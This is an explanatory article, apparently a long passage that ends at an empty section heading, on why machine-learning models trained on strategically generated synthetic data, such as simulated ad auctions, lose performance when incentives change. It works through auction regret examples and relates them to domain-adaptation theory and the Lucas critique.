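# Why models trained on strategically generated synthetic data fail when incentives shift at deployment

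## Synthetic data from strategic agents, and the incentives behind it

Synthetic data are records that a computer program generates to train or test a machine-learning model. Developers use them when real records are scarce, costly or private. Some of these programs simulate agents with goals of their own, such as bidders in an auction, sellers setting prices, publishers competing for a place in search results, or players of a game. Each agent acts to raise its own payoff, and its best action depends on what the others do. The resulting data are strategically generated, and a model trained on them learns how agents behave under the goals, rivals and rules that the simulation's designers chose.

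Those goals, rivals and rules may differ once the model is in use. For example, a large bidder may leave the market, or the auction house may change how it sets prices. When the remaining participants adjust, the model may forecast their behaviour wrongly or take actions that no longer work well. Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for any mismatch between training data and later data. Here it occurs because people and programs change their behaviour in response to new incentives, which game theory provides terms to describe.

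### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which decision makers know that their actions affect one another. Rasmusen (2005) introduces the idea in *The Rules of the Game* with two dry cleaners. OldCleaner already serves a town, and NewCleaner must decide whether to open there. The table gives each firm's profit in thousands of dollars, with NewCleaner's first.

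| | OldCleaner sets a low price | OldCleaner sets a high price |
|---|---|---|
| NewCleaner enters | −100, −50 | 100, 100 |
| NewCleaner stays out | 0, 50 | 0, 300 |

The numbers are payoffs. A strategy specifies an action for each thing a player might know when its turn comes. NewCleaner moves first, so its strategy is either to enter or to stay out. OldCleaner sees that decision before setting its price, so its strategy has to include a price for each case (for instance, "high if NewCleaner enters, low if it stays out").

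A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If π is payoff, s<sub>i</sub> is player i's strategy and s<sub>−i</sub> is everyone else's, then s<sub>i</sub>* is a best response when π<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>*, s<sub>−i</sub>) ≥ π<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>) for every strategy s<sub>i</sub> available to player i. NewCleaner's best response is to enter if the price is high and stay out if it is low. OldCleaner does better with a high price whether NewCleaner enters (100 rather than −50) or stays out (300 rather than 50). An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Here NewCleaner enters and OldCleaner charges a high price, and neither would gain by switching alone.

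Players may also randomise, and their payoffs are then averages weighted by the probabilities. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) prove in *Multiagent Systems* that every game of this kind then has at least one equilibrium. Some of these games have several. For example, a couple who prefer different films, but would much rather go together than apart, are in equilibrium together at either film. If a simulation settled on one equilibrium, its records would not show the other.

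Rasmusen then uses the dry cleaners to show how a forecast goes wrong. He adds a 30% chance of a recession, which neither firm can foresee and which lowers the payoff of each operating firm by 60. Entering against a high price is now worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 on average, and entering against a low price is worth −118. An analyst who assumes OldCleaner's price is equally likely to be high or low values entry at −18 and predicts that NewCleaner will stay out. But after entry, OldCleaner earns 82 from a high price and loses 68 from a low one, so it will choose the high price and NewCleaner will enter. The analyst's mistake was to assign a fixed probability to a price that OldCleaner chooses based on its payoffs. A model fitted to a fixed record of behaviour can make the same mistake whenever the payoffs behind that behaviour change.

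### From simulation to training data

*AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024), one of the larger examples of strategically generated data, is a simulated advertising market modelled on a platform of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Software agents bid on behalf of advertisers for each chance to show someone an advertisement.

Each agent tries to win the advertising slots with the greatest total value to its advertiser, within its budget. It knows its own budget and its own estimate of each slot's value, but it may not know how much its rivals have left to spend. The agent chooses a single multiplier, α, and bids αv for a slot worth v to the advertiser.

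The simulation divides an advertising period into 48 steps. At each step, the agents submit bids, the auction determines the winners and prices, the winners' budgets shrink, and every agent can use the results to choose its next multiplier. An agent that spends heavily early leaves later slots to others, so each agent's bids affect the conditions the others face.

Su and colleagues recorded the play of 48 agents over 10 million advertising opportunities, which came to more than 500 million entries, each with details such as the estimated value, the bid and the result. The last step is to train a new bidder on that record. One method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what a recorded agent did in a given situation. Another, offline reinforcement learning, uses the recorded rewards to learn which actions earned the most, without placing any new bids. Both methods learn only from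 the competition in the record.

The advertising opportunities in this dataset come from a generative network fitted to real platform data. Su and colleagues compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 real ones and found broadly similar distributions, with some biases in the details. The bids come from bidding algorithms competing under set budgets. The match on shoppers' habits is therefore no evidence that the bids resemble those of real advertisers, which depends on whether the agents' goals, budgets and methods are similar to theirs.

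The data also need not show an equilibrium. Su and colleagues note that some of their agents may perform badly, but kept them for diversity. "Strategic" therefore means that agents respond to payoffs and to one another, which is weaker than requiring every agent to play a best response. Some simulators do not meet even this condition. AdCraft, an earlier simulator of search advertising, draws rivals' policies from preset probability distributions, which Su and colleagues consider too simple a model of competition.

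### Static and dynamic generation

How much the agents respond to one another depends on how the designers run the simulation. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write web documents that rank highly in search results, and compares two simulation procedures.

In static generation, a language model writes a document for a search query and revises it several times, with no competitors. A ranking program orders the revisions, and the highest and lowest become a training pair. In dynamic generation, several copies of a model compete on the same query over many rounds. Each copy revises its document after seeing the earlier rankings, and every round yields a new pair. Both methods use the same training step, which makes the model more likely to produce text like the higher-ranked document and less likely to produce text like the lower-ranked one.

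Static data still reflect incentives, since the ranking program determines what is rewarded, but they lack the reactions of rivals. Dynamic data contain reactions, but only from the rivals that took part, which in this case were copies of a single model. The word "dynamic" describes how the designers made the data, and a finished dynamic dataset is as fixed as a static one. Mordo and colleagues' agents can react to the recent rankings in their prompts, but their training stops before the competition starts.

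### Predicting others and acting among them

Some models trained on strategically generated data are predictors, which estimate what other agents will do. A predictor might estimate how likely a person is to book a hotel after reading a review that the seller selected. Others are policies, trained rules that map what an agent observes to what it does, such as an automated bidder or a publishing agent. *Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems* (Madmon, 2026) describes a research programme with projects on both.

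Predictors and policies fail in different ways and need different measures. For a predictor, the measure is prediction error, the gap between what the model predicts others will do and what they do. For a policy, it is regret, the gap between the policy's return in the new conditions and the return of the best response. The best response earns the attainable return, which is the most any policy could earn in those conditions.

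A large prediction error doesn't always reduce an agent's payoff. Suppose NewCleaner believes that OldCleaner will set a high price with probability p, when the true probability is 1. NewCleaner's expected payoff from entering is 82p − 118(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.59. If p is 0.6, the forecast is far off, but NewCleaner still enters and has zero regret. If p is 0.5, the forecast is only slightly worse, but NewCleaner stays out and misses a payoff of 82.

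Regret can also arise when the forecast is perfect. In a modified version of Rasmusen's example, a severe recession is certain and takes 120 from each operating firm. OldCleaner still prefers the high price after entry, because losing 20 is better than losing 170, and a predictor trained in normal times predicts this correctly. But a policy of always entering now loses 20, while staying out would lose nothing. The policy's return has fallen by 120 from 100 in a normal year. No policy could have avoided 100 of that drop, because the best attainable return fell from 100 to 0. The remaining 20 is regret, so treating the whole drop as a failure of the model would overstate the damage sixfold.

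### The argument for building incentives into the data

In their December 2025 perspective paper *Strategic Generative AI for Machine Learning in Economic Environments*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that synthetic data for economic settings must reflect the participants' incentives. Standard machine learning treats the data distribution as fixed and external. In a market, each participant's behaviour depends on what the others want and believe, so the distribution depends on how they interact. If a generator leaves this out, models trained on its data may perform well in isolation but badly among other decision makers. They propose that designers specify the agents' goals and what the agents can observe, then produce the data by letting the agents learn or by computing an equilibrium.

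They support the claim with two earlier studies, one on predicting people's choices in persuasion games and one on the search-ranking agents. In both, data that captured the interaction produced better models than data that left it out. These comparisons bear directly on the claim, but they are not independent confirmation, because Madmon and Tennenholtz co-authored both studies.

They then acknowledge that models trained on strategically generated data "can still fail when deployed under altered incentive ...", since preferences, competitors, the set of possible actions and market conditions may change. This limit follows from their argument. If behaviour depends on incentives, a record of behaviour is evidence about the incentives that held when it was made, and simulating one market more faithfully does not produce a simulation of another. They state the limitation in a paragraph, but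 run no experiment on it and don't estimate how large the resulting losses are.

Measurements have to come from other work, and much of the best evidence comes from self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Madmon and Tennenholtz distinguish their proposal from self-play, which they describe as improving a policy inside a fixed and fully specified environment, using the games it generates as internal samples for updating that policy. They want to produce data for training or testing other systems. They also have looser environments in mind, where agents see only part of the situation and act by writing free text, so nobody can list the possible strategies in advance.

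Despite these differences in purpose and setting, the underlying mechanism is the same. Self-play data also come from agents that respond to payoffs and to one another, and a self-play policy also reflects the opponents it met in training. Fixed rules make self-play a poor model of a market, but they also make it useful for controlled experiments. A researcher can swap the opponent or remove an action, hold everything else constant, and in small games compute the best response exactly. Such experiments can show that a failure happens and why, but they are less reliable for estimating how large it would be in a market where agents negotiate in prose.

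### The four parts of the incentive landscape

The incentive landscape has four parts, taken from Madmon and Tennenholtz's list of possible changes: preferences, competitors, available actions and market conditions. Rasmusen describes a game in similar terms, by its players, actions, payoffs and information.

Preferences are what an agent values, and how much. The table assumes that OldCleaner's owner cares about profit. An owner who would accept a loss to punish a newcomer would respond to entry with a low price, and NewCleaner would stay away if it knew this. In the advertising market, an advertiser's preferences change if it previously had only a budget and starts to insist on a maximum cost per sale.

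The term "competitors" covers the other agents in the market and their strategies. A competitor can therefore count as changed even if its goals stay the same, for example because it bought better bidding software.

Available actions are the options open to each agent. If OldCleaner could also offer home delivery, the table would need another column, and records of past play would not contain the numbers to fill it.

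Market conditions are everything else that determines how actions lead to results, including demand, costs, the rules of an auction or ranking, and what each participant can observe. They also include customers who only react to prices. Rasmusen, for example, counts the dry cleaners' customers as part of the environment because they do not try to influence anyone's behaviour.

Preferences and market conditions can be confused because a change in either alters the payoffs in the table. A recession lowers OldCleaner's profit, but its owner still wants profit as much as before. Someone who sees only the prices may be unable to tell whether preferences or market conditions have changed.

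A change in payoffs also doesn't always change what agents do. Rasmusen's recession lowers every operating firm's payoff by 60, but NewCleaner would still enter and OldCleaner would still charge the high price, even if both knew the recession was coming. A model trained on normal years would predict both moves correctly. NewCleaner's best response changes only when the recession lowers its payoff by more than 100.

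## A worked example: a bidder trained on simulated auctions

In a simple auction, we can calculate exactly how much a trained bidder loses when incentives change. Real projects use far richer simulations. *AIGB-R1* (2026), for example, describes an advertising bidder trained in a simulator built from AuctionNet, against several standard bidding algorithms. To check the simulator, its developers compared quantities such as the highest rival bid with AuctionNet's own test data. Even a close match would not show how the bidder would do against other rivals or under other rules. The example below has one item, one round of bidding and no budgets, so we can work that out with a few lines of algebra.

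### The equilibrium bid

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit if it does. As *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains, the only thing about the rivals that affects a bidder's best bid is the distribution of their highest bid. If G(b) is the chance that a bid of b beats them all, a bidder who values the item at v chooses b to maximise its expected profit, G(b)(v − b).

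Suppose there are n bidders, and each knows only its own value for the item. Values run from 0 to 1, with money in units of $100. The chance that a bidder's value is below v is v<sup>a</sup>, so all values are equally likely when a = 1, and high values are more common when a is larger. A profit of x gives a bidder utility x<sup>r</sup>. A risk-neutral bidder has r = 1 and cares only about its average profit. A risk-averse bidder has r below 1 and will give up some profit for a better chance of winning.

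Now suppose every rival bids a fixed fraction c of its value. A bid of b beats one rival if that rival's value is below b/c, which has probability (b/c)<sup>a</sup>. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/c)<sup>m</sup>, where m = a(n − 1). The bidder therefore maximises

(b/c)<sup>m</sup> (v − b)<sup>r</sup>.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives m/b = r/(v − b), and so

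b = v · m/(m + r) = v · a(n − 1)/(a(n − 1) + r).

This holds as long as b is no higher than c, the most that any rival ever bids, since bidding more than c gains nothing. If everyone bids this fraction of their value, each bidder is best responding to the others, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

*Auctions with an arbitrary distribution of valuations*, an appendix to Osborne's game theory textbook, derives the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders and any distribution of values. Using v<sup>a</sup> as the distribution gives the formula above with r = 1. *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025) proves the formula for two risk-averse bidders and equally likely values, where the bid is v/(1 + r).

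### Training, and three measures of failure

The training simulation has two risk-neutral bidders and equally likely values (n = 2, a = 1, r = 1), so both bid half their value. A model that copies these bids learns the rule v/2 with no training error. Bidders that learn by trial and error can also learn this rule. Rawat (2024), in *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, trained bidders by self-play and checked them against known equilibria, including this one, and reports that the method works in simple auctions.

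With value v, the model wins with probability v and gains v/2 when it wins, so it earns v²/2 on average. For an item worth $100, it bids $50, which no rival exceeds, and earns $50. Averaged over all item values, it earns $16.67. Bichler and colleagues' numerical solution of the same auction gives about $16.7.

The rule v/2 is also a best response in training, so its regret there is zero. Rawat calls a strategy an ε-best response if no other strategy would earn more than ε extra. A developer can compute ε in the simulator and find it tiny, but the figure applies only to the simulator's rivals and rules.

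When incentives change, the model's loss is the sum of its regret and the fall in the maximum attainable return, as it was for the dry cleaner in a severe recession. If the model already had some regret in training, only the increase in regret would count towards the loss. The third measure, prediction error, is here the gap between the expected and actual chance that every rival will bid less than the model.

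The table applies these measures to an item worth $100 to the model, which still bids $50 and predicts that it will win every time. The prediction error is therefore 100% minus the chance of winning in the second column. The rivals have adjusted to the new conditions, but they have not learned that the model never bids above $50.

| Conditions | Chance that $50 wins | Model's return | Attainable return | Fall in attainable return | Regret |
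|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: one rival, bidding half its value | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 | – | $0 |
| Competitors: the rival leaves | 100% | $50.00 | $100.00 | −$50.00 | $50.00 |
| Competitors: four rivals (n = 5) | 15.3% | $7.63 | $20.00 | $30.00 | $12.37 |
| Market conditions: high values more common (a = 3) | 29.6% | $14.81 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $10.19 |
| Market conditions: second-price rule | 50% | $37.50 | $50.00 | $0 | $12.50 |
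| Preferences: risk-averse rival (r = ½) | 75% | $37.50 | $37.50 | $12.50 | $0 |
| Actions: the rival can see and match the bid | 50% | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $0 |

### More competitors, or none

With five bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to 0.8 of value. The model's $50 bid beats a given rival only if the item is worth less than $62.50 to that rival, and it beats all four with probability 0.625<sup>4</sup>, or 15.3%. The best response is to bid $80, which always wins and earns $20, while the model's bid earns 38% of that on average.

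The 38% is the same for every item value, because both bids are fixed fractions of that value. The drop in the best possible return does vary with value, and on a $50 item that return falls from $12.50 to about 63 cents. Averaged over all values, the model's return falls from $16.67 to $1.27, while the best response would earn $3.33. So about 87% of the average loss comes from the tougher competition and would affect any policy.

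When the only rival leaves, the model's return on the $100 item stays at $50, and its prediction that it will win is still correct. But with no minimum price, a bid of almost nothing would now win, so the model is giving up nearly $50. On cheaper items its return rises, because it now always wins. A developer who watched only returns would see steady or improving results from a policy that was now bidding far too much.

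### Higher values and a new payment rule

When a rises to 3, the average value rises from $50 to $75, and the equilibrium bid rises from half of a bidder's value to three quarters. The model still bids $50, which now wins only if the rival's value is below $66.67. The probability of that is (2/3)³, or 29.6%, and the model earns 59% of the best response's return.

Under a second-price rule, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. UTMDC's *Auction Theory* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Tokyo, shows that bidding one's full value is then never worse than any other bid, and that a bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average under either rule, counting auctions it loses as zero. The attainable return therefore stays at v²/2, or $50 on the $100 item. The model wins only when the rival's value is below $50, which happens half the time, and pays $25 on average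 when it wins. Its average return is therefore $37.50, or 75% of the attainable return, and the entire $12.50 shortfall is regret.

This loss occurs only if the rival adjusts its bids. If the rival kept bidding half its value, as real bidders might for a while after the auction format changes, the model would win the $100 item every time at an average price of $25, and its return would rise to $75.

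### A risk-averse rival

If the rival becomes risk-averse, with r = ½, it bids two thirds of its value. The model's $50 bid then wins only when the rival's value is below $75, so its return falls by 25%. Bidding v/2 is still the best response to this rival, so the model's regret is zero. The second-price rule also cuts the return by 25%, but the model could have avoided that loss by bidding differently.

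This happens because the rivals' fraction c drops out of the formula for the best bid. Raising c from ½ to ⅔ cuts the chance of winning by a quarter at every bid from zero to $50. Expected profit falls by the same proportion at each of those bids, so the most profitable one doesn't change. Bichler and colleagues prove this for any rival that bids a fixed fraction of its value, except that a bidder should never bid more than the rival's highest possible bid.

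By contrast, extra rivals and higher values change m, which determines how much the bidder gains by bidding more. In training, raising a bid by 10% makes it 10% more likely to win. Against four rivals, the same increase makes it 46% more likely to win, so the bidder would profit more by bidding above v/2.

Bichler and colleagues derive the bid of two thirds of value by assuming that each bidder thinks the other shares its attitude to risk, an error that psychologists call false consensus. If both know the truth, the equilibrium bids are no longer fixed fractions of value, and Bichler and colleagues have to compute them numerically. With a less risk-averse rival (r = 0.8), they find that the risk-neutral bidder's average return falls by about 8%. Under false consensus, the same rival would reduce it by 10%. Cox, Smith and Walker's model, described in EconPort's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in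 First-Price Auctions*, can also produce a bid of two thirds. In this model, each bidder knows its own attitude to risk but only the distribution of the others'. If nobody is risk-seeking, a bidder with r = ½ bids two thirds of value on items worth up to $75.

If the preferences of the model's own user change instead, the model's forecast of the rival is still correct, but its bids are chosen for the user's old goal. If the user becomes risk-averse with r = ½ and the rival doesn't change, the best bid for items worth up to $75 rises to two thirds of value. Bidding half on those items then gives the user about 92% of the utility that the best bid would.

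### A rival that can see the bid

In the last row of the table, the rival gains an action. It sees the model's bid before deciding and can win the item by matching it, which it does whenever the item is worth more to it than that bid. The model now has to beat the rival's full value instead of half of it, so a $50 bid wins half the time and the model's return halves to $25. In the formula, c rises from ½ to 1, so v/2 is once again the best response.

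*The Effect of Corruption on Bidding Behavior in First-Price Auctions* (Arozamena and Weinschelbaum, 2004) studies this advantage, which can come from a corrupt auctioneer or from a contract that lets one buyer match any offer. It proves that the other bidders should leave their bids unchanged if values follow a power distribution such as v<sup>a</sup>. For many common distributions, including the logistic, the Pareto and most truncated versions of the normal, they should bid more. In one Pareto example, they raise their bids so much that the seller's average revenue rises from 3 to 3.74, even though the favoured bidder sometimes wins at a lower price. The zero regret in the table therefore depends on the distribution chosen, and a model trained on Pareto values would have some regret.

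### What retraining can recover

Retraining changes the model's bids but not the rivals, their values or the auction. At best, it makes those bids a best response and recovers the regret. Against four rivals, a retrained model would bid $80 for the $100 item and earn $20, and further training would not bring back the $50 it used to earn. Against the risk-averse rival, or the rival that can see its bid, the model has no regret to recover.

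Retraining can even do harm if the model learns by copying. When the change is to four rivals, higher values or a second-price rule, the rivals have the same goal as the model, so copying their new bids would teach it the best response. The risk-averse rival has a different goal, but it looks like a good example to follow because it earns $13.54 on average while the model earns $12.50. Bichler and colleagues prove that a moderately aggressive bidder always out-earns a v/2 bidder in this auction. But if the model copied the rival and bid two thirds of its value, the model's average return would fall to $11.11.

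Only a change outside the model, such as a change to the auction's rules, can reverse a fall in attainable return. In 2025 a US court ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised parts of the advertising technology market. According to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), the conduct at issue included a "Last Look" policy, which let Google's exchange adjust its bids after seeing the best rival bid. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports that the later remedies order bans the practice for display advertising on the open web.

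Another remedy is to give bidders a way to keep their bids secret. In *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets*, Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel (2026) study auctions on the Ethereum blockchain in which some bidders are fast enough to react to others' bids. They show that a channel that credibly keeps bids secret removes this advantage. Such a channel is hard to make credible, because a seller that has made no binding promise gains by leaking bids whenever there are two or more fast bidders.

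## What training data can and cannot reveal about behaviour under new incentives

The losses in the auction example were easy to calculate because a formula gave the rivals' bids under each new set of conditions. A developer with only a log of past auctions has no such formula and must hope that a model that fits the log will keep working when incentives change. Learning theory and economics both have results on when that hope is reasonable.

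### Why a good fit is no guarantee

Training looks for a model with a low average loss on the data that agents produce under one set of incentives. A low loss on that data puts no limit on the model's loss once the incentives change. Suppose a model perfectly predicts whether firms will enter a market. If every firm does the opposite under new incentives, the model is always wrong, yet its training data and training loss are the same as before. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a review of the field, therefore calls the problem of generalizing to a new distribution unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

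Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for yes-or-no predictions that makes the necessary assumptions explicit. In words, it is

error under θ′ ≤ error under θ + distance between the situations + disagreement between the answers.

The distance term measures how much the mix of situations changes (covariate shift), and the disagreement term measures how often the correct answer for the same situation changes (posterior drift).

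Suppose a model uses a rival's value for an item to predict whether the rival will bid more than $50. In the training auction, two bidders each bid half their value and no item is worth more than $100, so the model correctly learns to always predict no. With five bidders, who each bid 0.8 of their value, a rival bids more than $50 in 37.5% of cases, so the model's error rises from zero to 37.5%. The distribution of values has not changed, so the distance term is zero and the disagreement term accounts for the entire error.

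A developer can estimate the distance between old and new situations without knowing any of the new answers, by training a classifier to tell them apart. Here the classifier would find no difference, which would be falsely reassuring. Estimating the disagreement requires records of what agents do under θ′. Ben-David and colleagues expect disagreement to be small, which is sensible for their examples, because a word that is a noun in a news story is usually still a noun in a medical abstract. When agents respond to incentives, disagreement is often a larger problem than distance.

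Giving the model the number of bidders as an extra input does not solve this. The correct answer for a given value and number of bidders is then the same in both landscapes, so the disagreement term falls to zero. But the training data contain no auctions with five bidders, so the distance term rises to its maximum and the bound becomes useless.

A better algorithm can't overcome this limit in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labelled examples from the new setting, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed just because the situations look similar and the correct answer to each one is fixed. In one of the paper's examples, the training points are evenly spaced along a line and all have the answer 0, while the new points lie in the gaps between them and all have the answer 1. The two sets look almost alike, but a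 simple rule that fits the first perfectly gets nearly all of the second wrong.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had met this problem decades earlier. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), Haavelmo imagines testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could establish an accurate relation between pedal pressure and top speed, which would be enough to drive the car at a chosen speed. But the relation could fail if any working part changed. Using Ragnar Frisch's term, Haavelmo says that such a relation has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations continuing to hold. The laws of friction have much more autonomy because they describe one part of the mechanism and hold whatever happens to the rest. "Rivals bid half their value" also has little autonomy, because it depends on the number of bidders, the distribution of values, the bidders' attitude to risk and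 the payment rule.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used this idea to criticise the large statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. These models consist of people's decision rules, such as how much of their income households spend. The best rule depends on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the rules, and a model fitted under the old policy gives the wrong answer about the new one. This argument is now called the Lucas critique, although Lucas credits much of it to earlier economists, including Frank Knight and John Muth.

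Sargent's *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (1980) uses American football to show how predictions based on past behaviour can fail when the rules change. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough to keep it, and a team deep in its own half usually kicks the ball away on the fourth. Someone who knew nothing about football could predict this from past games. If the league then allowed six downs, the prediction would fail because kicking on the fourth would waste two attempts, even though the team's wish to win, a primitive, had not changed.

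The resulting errors can be large. Lucas examines estimates of how much a tax credit for buying equipment would raise investment. The estimates assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent, but governments often want a temporary credit to bring investment forward during a slump. A permanent credit keeps new machines cheaper, so it also lowers the resale value of a machine bought today. When a credit lasts only a year, firms have a much stronger reason to buy now, because they can get a machine at a discount and it will soon be worth its full price again. In Lucas's model, a frequent but always short-lived credit has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. If the credit lasts one year on average and is absent for five, the ratio is about 4.5.

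More data would not fix this error. Lucas compares the true decision rules before a policy change with the true rules after it, so even a perfect estimate of the earlier rules would be wrong about the later ones. Forecasters in the 1970s did well over short periods, partly by adjusting their equations whenever recent errors showed a pattern, but Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the models could be used to compare policies. Likewise, a trained bidder's score on held-out auctions from its own simulator is not evidence that it will bid well under new incentives.

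Dynamic generation, in which agents adapt to one another over many rounds, does not avoid the Lucas critique. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic. They lacked evidence from any policy other than the one in force. Data from a thousand rounds of competition under one set of incentives similarly lack evidence from any other set.

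### How much the critique matters in practice

Lubik and Surico (2006) describe the Lucas critique as largely uncontested in theory. Economists disagree about how large its effects are. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, starts from the puzzle that simple models fitted to past data often seemed stable throughout the late twentieth century, even though many studies had found that the US central bank changed how it set interest rates during that period.

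To find out why, Rudebusch simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy and the central bank changes its rule about as much as historical estimates suggest. He then fitted a standard model without expectations to the simulated data. Although the Lucas critique applied by construction, the fitted model was very stable because the historical policy changes were modest and its parameters were not very sensitive to them. That sensitivity depends on the economy, however. In a simpler theoretical version where expectations matter a great deal, the coefficient linking output to its previous level varied by 0.28 across three policy rules, and by 0.42 when spending was twice as sensitive to interest rates.

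An earlier simulation by John Taylor also found modest effects, while one by Jesper Lindé found large ones. Rudebusch prefers Taylor's because it used an estimated model and realistic policies. But these results concern adjustments to a central bank's rule, so they give developers little reason to expect modest effects when a bidder faces a new payment rule or three extra rivals.

A second objection is that the primitives beneath decision rules may also change with policy, so modelling them instead of the rules may not solve the problem. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) fitted a model based on such primitives to US data and allowed its parameters to drift. They found strong evidence that the parameters did drift, and that those describing how firms and households set prices moved with inflation. These pricing parameters therefore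 look more like responses to conditions than primitives. Haavelmo anticipated this in 1944, writing that autonomy is relative and that any set of basic relations might follow from a still more basic one.

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that Lucas made a solvable problem sound hopeless. On this view, the difficulty is to separate the effect of policy on the economy from the effect of the economy on policy, and economists have tools for that, such as studying policy changes unrelated to economic conditions. These tools only work if the data contain such changes, and strategically generated data from a single set of incentives contain none.

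### Two markets, one log

Suppose a log lists bidders' values and bids, but not how many bidders took part in each auction or who won. All values are equally likely, and every bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. By the formula from the auction example, this log could come from a market with two risk-averse bidders (r = ½) or one with three risk-neutral bidders. A model trained on the log learns the same rule in both cases, and a longer log would not show which market produced it.

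Now suppose the model joins the auction on behalf of a risk-neutral user, and the other bidders adjust to the extra competition, assuming the newcomer shares their attitude to risk.

| | Two risk-averse bidders | Three risk-neutral bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Bids in the log | 0.67v | 0.67v |
| Their bids after the model joins | 0.80v | 0.75v |
| Model's best bid on a $100 item | $66.67 | $75.00 |
| Regret from using the other market's best bid | $1.18 | $1.59 |

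Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data rule out many explanations but leave more than one. If bidders bid a fraction c of their value, the formula gives c/(1 − c) = (n − 1)/r. This ratio is 2 in the log, so n − 1 = 2r. If nobody is risk-seeking, r is at most 1, and only these two markets fit. Adding one bidder raises the ratio to n/r, which is 4 in the first market and 3 in the second.

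The log still narrows the new bids to two possibilities, and the model can hedge between them. A bid of $71 on the $100 item has a regret of at most about 40 cents in either market. But only a different kind of record could show which possibility is correct. If the log gave the number of bidders, the developer could calculate r. Even a list of winners would be enough, since a bidder with value v wins with probability v against one rival and v² against two.

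### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

Two research fields try to recover the primitives directly. Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs from their actions, usually by assuming the players are in equilibrium. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for an agent that makes a series of decisions, assuming it acts at least roughly in its own interest. Both are limited because a choice shows which option an agent preferred but not by how much.

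In the dry cleaner example from the first section, if OldCleaner always charges a high price after NewCleaner enters, we can infer that the high price pays it at least as much as the low one. The high price actually earns it $150,000 more, but a gap of $10,000 would produce the same record. Payoffs of zero for every outcome would also fit the record, since every action would then be a best response. Now suppose the town offers $60,000 to any dry cleaner that charges a low price. OldCleaner would refuse if the gap were $150,000 and accept if it were $10,000, and its past behaviour gives no reason to favour either forecast.

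Researchers often narrow the range by assuming that payoffs take a particular mathematical form. A good fit is weak support for that assumption if the form can fit almost anything. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of this flexibility for prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. The test measures how badly a model fits randomly generated behaviour, on a scale where 0 means it can fit anything and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. For gambles with two outcomes, a popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28, so its excellent fit to real choices may partly reflect flexibility. Observing the same agents under several sets of payoffs would provide better evidence. If OldCleaner refused a subsidy of $60,000 and accepted one of $160,000, its gap would have to lie between the two.

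### Situations that equilibrium play never reaches

A log that records every relevant variable can still lack examples that a model needs. In the original two-bidder auction, nobody bids more than $50, so the log contains no evidence of what an $80 bid would earn. Against four rivals, $80 is the best bid for a $100 item. A policy trained on that log must extrapolate to evaluate an $80 bid, and the training loss doesn't penalise a bad estimate.

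Haavelmo distinguishes a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a given set of data it explains. The number of bidders has a large potential influence on bids, but in a log where every auction has two bidders, its factual influence is zero, and a method that keeps only the inputs that improve predictions would discard it. Haavelmo describes economists making this mistake when they drop parts of a theory because the data look simpler than expected, and then lack those parts when they need them to explain a later break.

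In strategic settings, the situations missing from the data are often the ones that explain behaviour. Suppose NewCleaner stays out of the town every year and OldCleaner charges a high price. OldCleaner's owner might be ready to start a price war against any newcomer, or demand might be so low that a second firm would lose money anyway. The recorded actions are the same in both cases, because the owner never has to start a price war if the threat of one keeps NewCleaner out. If the owner then sold the business to someone who cared only about profit, NewCleaner would enter in the first case and stay out in the second.

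Researchers' choices about what to study create similar gaps. Liang describes a simple model of how people play unfamiliar games. The model assumes that each player best responds to an opponent who chooses at random, and it predicted play very well in the games that laboratories had used. Liang and Drew Fudenberg then trained an algorithm to find games in which the model was likely to fail, and had people play them. The model predicted badly in those games, although people's play followed consistent patterns. Its earlier success had depended partly on which games experimenters had chosen.

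Adding agents that sometimes act badly or at random puts more situations into the data, as do the weak bidders that AuctionNet keeps for diversity. The added data is less useful for predicting how rivals would react to a lasting change, because they may ignore an occasional odd bid but would respond if such bids became normal.

### Several equilibria, and sudden jumps

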